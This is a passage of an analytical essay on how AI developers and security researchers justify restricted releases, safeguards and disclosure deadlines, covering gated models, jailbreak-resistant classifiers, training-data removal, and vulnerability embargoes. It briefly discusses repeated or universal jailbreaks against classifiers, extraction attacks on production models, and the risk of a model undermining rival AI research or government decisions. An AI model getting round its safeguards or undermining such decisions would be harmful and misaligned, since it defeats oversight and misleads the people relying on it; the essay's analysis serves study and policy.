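But because no rule required the restriction, Anthropic could have opened the model to everyone the following week without breaching its policy, and an outsider could not have pointed to a condition it had failed to meet. The company used its own judgement to make a cautious decision in April, and it could use that judgement to make a less cautious one later, when a rival has released something similar or it needs revenue.

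The footnote rules out the Responsible Scaling Policy as the source of the decision but does not name another, so the source could be the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage, and a large cyberattack could plausibly cause that much damage. When a danger missing from a company's framework changes a decision, the company should add it to the framework if it wants readers to take the framework as a guide to what it will do.

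### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two months later, Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, both have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and released Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

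The safeguards had changed, but the model was no less dangerous. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview and far better than Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity. In the formula's terms, *d* was high, and Anthropic released the model because it believed it had made *f* small.

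This decision follows from the reason Anthropic gave in April. It restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it, and wrote that it was working on safeguards for later models. It then opened access to a version that blocked those uses and kept the unblocked version for defenders. OpenAI's published worries about GPT-2 did not predict its later releases nearly as well.

The argument depends on the classifiers being hard to bypass, and a low failure rate per request doesn't guarantee that. If a classifier stopped 99% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A developer can spot repeated attempts and close the account, but the attacker can open another. A universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, is a more serious danger because it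 would bring *f* close to 1 for everyone who learned it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published after a government order forced the company to disable both models in June, describes thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The attackers included the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. None had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also wrote that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any model at present. Its case for release was therefore that the safeguards were hard enough to break, but it did not say in advance how hard was enough.

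Widening access also created risks from the model's own misconduct, as distinct from misuse by hostile users. In the June card, Anthropic considered two new risks of this kind. The model might undermine research at other large AI developers, or it might undermine decisions inside major governments. Neither had mattered as much when the only customers were a few software organisations. Anthropic still judged this kind of risk to be low.

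It had become less comfortable about biological risks since April. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 therefore has new classifiers for biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

### A safeguard that also protects the business

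Fable 5 also has classifiers whose purpose is harder to judge. They detect distillation (training one model on another's output) and work that would speed up frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it was concerned about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, but that it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

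Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. A safeguard that enforces this rule serves Anthropic's business whether or not it makes anyone safer, and Anthropic calls the restrictions "competitive use safeguards" in a later heading of the same card. The safety reason could still be true. Anthropic did not invent it for the launch, because it had raised the concern four months earlier, in a February risk report.

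A safety motive and a competitive motive would lead to different rules for a rival whose safeguards are as strong as Anthropic's. Anthropic says it is worried about developers who lack good safeguards, so this rival should be able to get an exemption. A company that wanted only to hold back competitors would refuse it. The classifiers respond to the topic of a request, so they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. An approval route for careful developers, like the one for cybersecurity partners, would fit the safety reason better.

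Anthropic changed this safeguard within two days of the launch so that it too passes requests to an Opus model. The card's changelog records the change but gives no reason. The rationale for a hosted release can therefore go out of date within days, and a changelog is useful only if it gives the reason for each change.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted its new model for a much shorter time. On 30 September 2026, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the model for coding, office work and cyber defence in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google first gave it to selected organisations in its Fairwind Program, which it had started earlier that month for governments and other trusted defenders. These organisations could use the model without the usual safeguards, as indicated by the title *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*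 (Kovacs, 2026).

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google said it was restricting access to prevent misuse by hackers. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would collect feedback from testers before making the model widely available. It had also designed the model to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

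Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and announced this in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The same day, it published a post on safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and the detailed evidence, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). The report covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control, outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks and the rules for trusted access.

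| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (Mythos Preview) | Project Glasswing partners | A full system card with a section on the release decision |
| 9 June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | The public with safeguards; vetted partners with fewer | A full system card with tests of the safeguards |
| 30 September (Gemini 4 Argon) | Vetted cyber defenders | An announcement citing hackers, a phased approach and testers' feedback |
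| 13 October (Gemini 4 Argon) | The public | A detailed safety and security report |

Anthropic published its evidence when it restricted a model, while Google published most of its evidence when it lifted a restriction. Google's timing is defensible because general access exposes far more people to the model, so it needs a stronger justification than restricted access does. But during the thirteen days before Google lifted the restriction, outsiders had little evidence to judge whether the restriction was necessary, too weak or mainly good publicity.

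Google's reasons are also in tension. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), which introduced the Fairwind Program, a Google vice president described early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities. Thirteen days is very little time for a hospital or a power company to do that. Defenders may not need longer if the public version reliably refuses to give attackers the dangerous abilities, but then the safeguards justify the general release and the head start adds little.

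The delay could still have been useful for testing the safeguards with real users, which Google's promise of feedback suggests was its purpose. To show that it was useful, Google would have to identify something it changed, or would have changed, because of what the testers found. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether anyone learned anything from a phase with a planned end, and the same was true of OpenAI's stages in 2019.

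The planned order of access raises a different doubt. According to Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber*, wider access was to begin with paying API users and AI Ultra subscribers. Paying customers are easier to identify than anonymous ones, which has some safety value, and there are fewer of them, but criminals can pay for a subscription too. Google's safety reason explains why defenders came first, but revenue or limited computing capacity better explains why subscribers came second.

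### Removing dangerous data

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on controlling access, because it intended to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot released the new model on 23 October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) says the company published the weights on 4 November.

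Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks to 19%. But it reduced the model's improvement over its predecessor by only about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48. The comparison with the predecessor matters more for a release decision, because attackers who had the old model can now download one that succeeds more than twice as often.

Moonshot is probably sincere about its reason, since it accepted a lower score on a test where developers like to do well. But the reason does not justify the decision by itself. A developer that publishes weights needs to explain why the remaining ability is acceptable, and a drop from 90.5% to 81% is not such an explanation. Moonshot would also have reduced the danger if the score had fallen only to 89%.

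Hacking ability is hard to remove in this way because much of it consists of understanding code, which customers want the model to do. In biology, harmful abilities may be easier to separate from useful ones. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released it with several partners in February 2025. Brixi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then tested the model and found that it handled these viruses poorly. They published the weights, code and training data.

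The Evo 2 team's reason fits its decision more closely than Moonshot's does. The team named a danger, removed the data most relevant to it and measured whether the model had lost the ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ability could be restored by training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The altered model got better at predicting viruses it had not been trained on. It could also pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, but it scored only 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

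So removing data did not make Evo 2 permanently safe, but an attacker would need the sequences, computing power and some skill to recover even a weak ability. That excludes many of the people Shevlane and Dafoe worry about most, who can use knowledge but could not have produced it. However, unlike gating by user, removing data gives a vaccine researcher and a terrorist the same reduced model. The developer cannot make an exception for the researcher without creating a second model and deciding who may have it.

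### Who admits the users

When a developer reserves a more dangerous version for approved users, its safety case depends on whom it approves. Google describes its approval procedure in more detail than Anthropic does in the release section of the Mythos Preview card. In that section, Anthropic identifies its partners by the kind of software they maintain and doesn't explain how to apply or contest a refusal.

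According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Admitted organisations may give access only to their own security teams, must track those teams' use and may not share the model. They can use it to simulate attacks, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research. These conditions are sensible, but Google lets the organisations choose the individual users. Flynn counted more than 650 partners in the programme at the beginning of September. Ten users at each would make more than 6,500 people, any of whom could misuse the access or lose a password.

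Applicants get less information about refusals. Google tells them to contact their Google Cloud account team and promises a response to "eligible partners who meet our criteria". An organisation that hears nothing can hardly tell whether Google has rejected its application or not yet read it, and has no stated reason to dispute. A mistaken refusal could leave a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software less protected than a large bank.

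Fable 5's refusals are more open in that users can see them. Its classifiers block requests rather than people, and Anthropic's apps tell users when another model has answered. Someone with a legitimate question learns that the safeguard has stopped it and can rephrase it or complain that the safeguard is too broad, as many users did. They have no say in what Anthropic blocks, but the refusals give outsiders evidence of how the rule works in practice.

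The application route also mixes safety with sales. Google has a good safety reason to run the model in its own cloud, where it can monitor the model and enforce its conditions. But Google directs applicants who are not yet Google Cloud customers to a page on becoming one. An electricity company that uses a competitor's cloud needs protection just as much. Google's safety reason would be easier to believe if it admitted such companies on equal terms, without requiring them to buy anything else.

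The cost of a restriction to the developer is informative for the same reason. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, so the restriction was at least partly against its commercial interest. This evidence is not conclusive, because a restricted launch attracts attention and a developer short of computing power may have little capacity to sell. Anthropic's restrictions closely matched the cybersecurity danger in both April and June, which is better evidence that safety influenced the decision. Neither kind of evidence shows whether safety influenced the use of classifiers against competing developers, because that restriction costs Anthropic little and matches its commercial interest as closely as it matches the danger.

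### An outside gatekeeper

Some researchers have let another organisation decide who can use their work. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Many of the redesigned sequences got past the screening software. The team then helped the software's makers improve it, and the improved version caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to produce working proteins.

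Other scientists would need the sequences and code to check these results and build better screening, but anyone who wanted to evade screening could use them too. The team published the paper and placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's authors, described the arrangement in *When AI meets biology* (2025). Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries to working software, and approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

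The arrangement addresses two problems that the AI companies left open. It provides for making material public when the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system, so IBBIS does not depend financially on admitting customers or refusing competitors. IBBIS is not fully separate from Microsoft, which chose and funded it, but the committee that reads the applications has no product to sell to the applicants.

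An AI company would have to adapt this arrangement. IBBIS hands over a fixed set of files for a narrow scientific purpose, while a developer has to monitor thousands of people who use a model every day for work that looks much like an attack. The developer would probably have to keep doing that monitoring itself. It could still let an outside body set the admission criteria, explain refusals and hear appeals, since none of these tasks requires access to the weights.

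## How do security embargoes justify a publication date?

While IBBIS controls who may see dangerous material, computer security researchers more often control when it becomes public. A security embargo is an agreed delay before anyone publishes a vulnerability, so that the software's maintainers can fix it first. OpenAI used the terms of this practice for GPT-2 but did not adopt the fixed deadline that many security researchers use.

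A deadline for publishing a security flaw is a compromise in an old argument, which Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) summarise in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws openly to force defenders to act, while software vendors prefer to be told privately so they have time to write a patch. A deadline gives vendors secrecy, but only for a fixed time.

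### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually has six steps:

1. A finder, who may be an independent researcher or a company's security team, discovers a flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software, and states a deadline.
3. If the vendor does not reply, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder may bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
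4. The vendor writes and tests a patch.
5. The vendor releases the patch, and users install it.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, which help other people check the patch and look for similar flaws.

The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software made by Google and other companies. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix, plus a 14-day grace period if it commits to releasing it within that period (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, users get time to install the fix before the details are published.

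| What the vendor does after a report on day 0 | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 40 | Day 70 |
| Commits to a fix during the grace period and releases it on day 100 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Has no fix for a flaw that attackers are already using | Day 7 |

A vendor that works quickly can therefore see the details published sooner than one that does nothing, because its users have had 30 days to install a patch, while the other vendor's users have nothing to install.

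OpenAI and Google had to justify each stage of their model releases separately. Project Zero justified its deadline once, in public, and applies the same deadline to flaws it finds later. It therefore can't tailor its reasons to a particular vendor, and the vendor knows the publication date as soon as it receives the report. The secrecy also ends on that date unless somebody acts to extend it, whereas Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview had no end date.

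Only exceptions to the rule need a new reason. By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest delay, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Project Zero lists all ten with the number of days but no reasons, so outsiders can see that exceptions are rare but can't judge whether they were justified.

No outside body approves Project Zero's deadline, and Google could drop it. The deadline was meant to keep vendors from vetoing publication, because Project Zero's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

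### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Vendors nearly always meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, a total of 96.9%. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

Vendors also became faster at fixing flaws. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, found that they took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, 54 days for 2020 and 52 for 2021. But Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the average could shift if Project Zero's researchers changed what they studied, even if no vendor improved. Vendors may also give Project Zero's reports priority because they know the team will publish.

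None of these figures includes a comparison group. The most useful evidence that does comes from an older study by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of information on vulnerabilities, to estimate how disclosure affected patching. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure led them to patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC was not handling the flaw, perhaps because they had weaker communication with whoever was. A journal version was published later as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

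However, Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted how long the flaws, from 2001 to 2003, went unpatched, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Both results could be right. If people tend to keep the most serious flaws private, and vendors fix serious flaws first, private flaws will look faster to fix even if publicity helps. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only as accurately as severity was measured. The study also concerns actual disclosure, while a deadline works mainly through the threat of disclosure.

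I would put more weight on these results together than on any one of them, but even together they support only the conclusion that deadlines probably make vendors patch faster, by an amount nobody has measured well.

Project Zero's own experiments are better evidence of whether written reasons guide a policy. In 2020 the team began publishing details on day 90 even if the vendor had released a fix much earlier. It expected vendors to patch sooner so that users would have more of the 90 days to install the fix. Willis (2021), also of Project Zero, reported that patching did not speed up noticeably and that vendors still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. The team replaced the rule with the present one, which gives users a separate 30 days to update. Because the team had stated what the policy was supposed to achieve, it could see that the policy had failed, whereas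 OpenAI left itself no such way to judge its GPT-2 policy.

Willis also expected to start gradually reducing the deadline by cutting it to 84 days in 2022, but it was still 90 days in July 2025.

By then the team had turned to the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival on users' devices. A chip designer may fix its driver quickly, but a phone owner stays exposed until the phone's maker passes the fix on. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details, so that companies further down the chain know a fix is coming. Delays like this can also undermine an embargo, because anyone who can read a fix in public code has time to work out the flaw before users are protected. For 27 flaws in WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, Schoen found that the fix appeared in the public code after an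 average of 12 days, but users waited another 61 for the release.

The public list from this trial also lets readers check whether Google exempts its own products. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed six flaws that had passed the deadline unfixed, and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of those had gone 231 days without a fix. The deadline had not made Google fix them, but the list at least made that public.

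### Can the same process work for flaws in AI models?

Security embargoes have worked for some AI research. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how they recovered one complete layer of weights from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public interface. They obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights, deleted them afterwards, and told every company they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The researchers then published the method, but at OpenAI's request left out a figure that would have revealed the internal size of a newer model.

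This case resembles ordinary software disclosure because the flaw lay in what the interface returned to users. The companies could fix that on their own servers and protect everyone at once, which makes a hosted model easier to patch than a phone.

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. They warned that blocking their method would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text. A software patch normally removes the flaw, but the developer of a language model may only be able to block the known ways of exploiting it, in which case the finder has to decide whether that counts as a fix.

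Researchers who find such flaws often have nobody obvious to tell. Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a shared reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of problems, not only conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and user organisation the flaw might affect.

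A coordination centre would matter because one flaw can affect many models. Developers use similar methods and data, so a way around one company's safeguards may work on its competitors' models. The finder must then either tell all of them or leave some exposed when the details become public. But telling more developers makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. The centre would need a published rule for who receives reports, and a way to stop the slowest developer from delaying the rest.

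Open weights cause a harder problem, because a corrected model does not replace the copies people already have. This matters less when the flaw hurts the people holding those copies. If outsiders can hijack a company's customer service assistant, the company has good reason to install the corrected version, as it would any software update. But when the flaw is in a safeguard against misuse, the person holding the old copy may be the one the safeguard was meant to stop, and that person will not update, whatever the deadline.

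In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against applying conclusions from computer security to their own field. They gave the example of Aaron Gokaslan, who copied GPT-2 and criticised OpenAI for delaying its release by several months when software researchers often wait only about one. A month is often enough to patch software, but GPT-2 had no patch, so the comparison could not show that one month was the right delay or that several months was too long.

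Even when nobody can repair a flaw, its finder can justify delaying publication if somebody will use the time, for example to move a vulnerable model out of a hospital's records system. The finder should then base the deadline on how long that work takes, rather than defaulting to 90 days.

### What happens when AI finds the flaws

The 90-day custom also rested on the assumption that finding flaws was slow. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, by 2 November 2026 the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software in about a year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 that the firms had not reviewed. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

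Flaws are clearly being found faster than they are repaired, though that fraction doesn't show that the other projects failed, since some reports were new and patches take time. At an earlier count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of some 23,000 candidates, and VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. By November Anthropic had reported a larger share, but the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,000 to about 33,000.

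Anthropic decided to give overloaded maintainers less time, and explained why in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026.

| Anthropic's rule | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contact a coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
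| Publish full details after a patch | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argued that two assumptions behind the old deadline no longer hold. Models can now help write fixes, so repairs can be faster than when people worked alone. A flaw found with one model is also increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. The company said it was seeing more of this rediscovery but did not publish a rate.

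The case for a 30-day embargo depends heavily on the missing rate, which is how often attackers find the same flaws themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month. Over a three-month embargo, that chance is about 14%, and secrecy is worth keeping. If the monthly chance is 30%, it rises to about 66% over three months, and a vendor that finishes its patch in one month cuts it to 30%. But if the vendor misses the shorter deadline, publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker who reads about it. The case for 30 days therefore also depends on how many vendors will speed up.

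Project Zero's tracker gives a rough idea of how quickly vendors close reports. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that it listed as closed as of 3 November, vendors had closed 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. These vendors had a 90-day deadline, so some could presumably have moved faster, but the count leaves out reports that were still open.

AI also weakens an old argument for publishing on time. Project Zero had said that releasing details of a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of skill and labour. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it described the model turning known but not yet widely patched flaws into working exploits. If attackers have similar tools, publishing an unpatched flaw is more dangerous than it was. In its November explanation, Anthropic discussed the falling value of secrecy but not this added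 danger.

Project Zero is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. This seems the better design, because the team can see how vendors cope with 60 days before it moves to 30.

Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows for slower repairs. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic may allow longer for unusually complex fixes. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, which gives a busy maintainer a small incentive to choose the lower rating and gain 15 days. It promises to explain adjustments for exceptional circumstances only "as appropriate".

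The company also tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. This is considerate, because a volunteer who can fix two flaws a month could not meet a 30-day deadline for ten. But the deadline runs only from the day Anthropic sends a report, so a confirmed flaw can wait for months beforehand without breaching it. Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. A shorter deadline combined with slower reporting may only move the delay to the period before the report, which the deadline does not cover. Anthropic could fix this by publishing how long confirmed flaws wait before it reports them.

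It also has not kept strictly to its existing rule. In November it disclosed that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. It did not say why it had let the deadline pass. It may well have been right to spare overloaded volunteers, but a standing rule is useful only if exceptions to it are explained.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

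During an embargo, the finder has to ask others to trust claims they can't fully check. In April, Anthropic said it could give few details of the flaws Mythos Preview had found because more than 99% of them remained unpatched. That was a good reason to withhold details, but Anthropic also used those undisclosed flaws as part of its case for restricting the model.

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document changes the string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. Anthropic writes up a flaw, publishes the hash and keeps the text private until the embargo ends. It then publishes the text, and anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

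A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time the hash appeared. The date Anthropic lists cannot establish on its own when that was, because it comes from the company's own records and, Anthropic says, can be earlier than the hash. An outsider can establish a date independently by saving a copy of the ledger. A match also does not show that a flaw is serious. VulnCheck complained that Claude's severity scores looked inflated and that Anthropic had not published how it reached them. By November the dashboard could show separate ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, so readers can at least see where they disagree.

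A developer could use the same technique to show that its reasons for releasing a model were not written afterwards. Before testing began, it would write down which results would make it withhold the model, and publish only a hash of that text. After the decision, it would reveal the text. It could still cheat by preparing several versions and revealing the convenient one, so it would have to list every commitment and leave the withdrawn ones visible, as Anthropic does in its ledger.

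## Do statements required by conferences and journals change what is published?

AI companies and people who find software flaws mostly decide for themselves whether to explain a release, but a conference can require every author to do so. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to discuss the work's broader impact on society, including possible harms. These statements were not quite release rationales, because authors did not have to say why their code or weights should be public. But the rule produced 1,898 published statements, and several groups of researchers have since studied what authors wrote and how reviewers responded.

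### The 2020 rule

The idea came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained that computing researchers described the benefits of their work but left out the risks. They wanted to use the gatekeeping power of peer review to change this. The organisers of NeurIPS also had a more immediate problem, because critics on Twitter had attacked several papers the conference accepted in 2019, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that the previous year's committee had told them this needed to be dealt with.

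NeurIPS therefore required authors to add a statement covering good and bad outcomes, and the statement did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, in which specialists gave an opinion that informed the decision to accept or reject it.

The organisers did not make clear how much the statements mattered. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection "for ethical considerations". The two rules are compatible, because research can be objectionable even when its statement is well written. But authors had little reason to put effort into a statement that could not by itself get their paper rejected.

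### What authors wrote

Most NeurIPS authors wrote a paragraph for their statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed if their work was very theoretical or general. Three-quarters of the papers classed as theory still contained some attempt at a statement.

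Authors wrote more readily about benefits than drawbacks. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as praise, even without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that 30% mentioned efficiency, 24% bias and 19% privacy. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. A few argued that their method only improved on what people could already do, and so was unlikely to enable misuse. This is a marginal-risk argument, but an author who makes it in two sentences has not estimated how much the improvement adds to the risk.

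Nanayakkara and colleagues also think that most authors wrote their statements near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced. In a survey of 50 researchers that both groups cite, most spent less than two hours on the task. A statement written that late can hardly change the research, though its authors could still decide to withhold the code or the model. Neither study compared the statements with what authors later released, so neither can show whether anyone withheld anything.

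### When the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Authors had to state whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and could put that discussion anywhere in the paper. The discussion counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page.

Most authors stopped writing about societal impact. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, about 33%. The year before, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at one. The search could have missed some discussions, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none. So a requirement changes what authors write.

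It is much less clear that writing the statements changed what researchers did. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 231 of the statements from 2021. In 26 of them (11%), researchers proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five they had carried one out. One of the five was a faster algorithm, which the researchers presented as a way to reduce the environmental impact of training. About 14% of the statements mentioned malicious users, often as something the researchers could not control. Other researchers left the problem to whoever applied the method, their whole subfield or future research.

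Statements that attribute a risk to the whole subfield, like those that compare a model with its competitors, make it seem that no single paper adds any risk. Some ethics reviewers accepted this reasoning. One wrote that the potential for misuse was not "particularly unique" to the type of image generator in the paper, and that this kind of concern did not rule out acceptance.

### How many papers did reviewers stop?

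Very few. The table includes NAACL, a conference on language processing that ran a similar process.

| Conference | Papers referred for ethics review | Papers rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 (main track) | 265 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | 143 in the main track | 1 |

The 2020 figures come from Shevlane, and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four rejections. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

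In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, the organisers (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that changes were made, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected another because the necessary changes could not realistically have been made before the deadline for final versions.

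In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted, while in 2021 they saw every flagged paper, so the drop from four rejections in 13 to one in 265 does not mean that reviewers had become more lenient. The organisers also described ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The ethics reviewers only gave advice, and the organisers, who made the final decision in the most serious cases, did not want to police submissions.

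Reviewers were poor at finding the papers that deserved attention, so the low number doesn't show that nearly all the papers were harmless either. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. Reviewers on one side flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. The organisers had to run a keyword search late in the process to find papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged. When two of the specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed on whether it raised an ethical issue about a quarter of the time.

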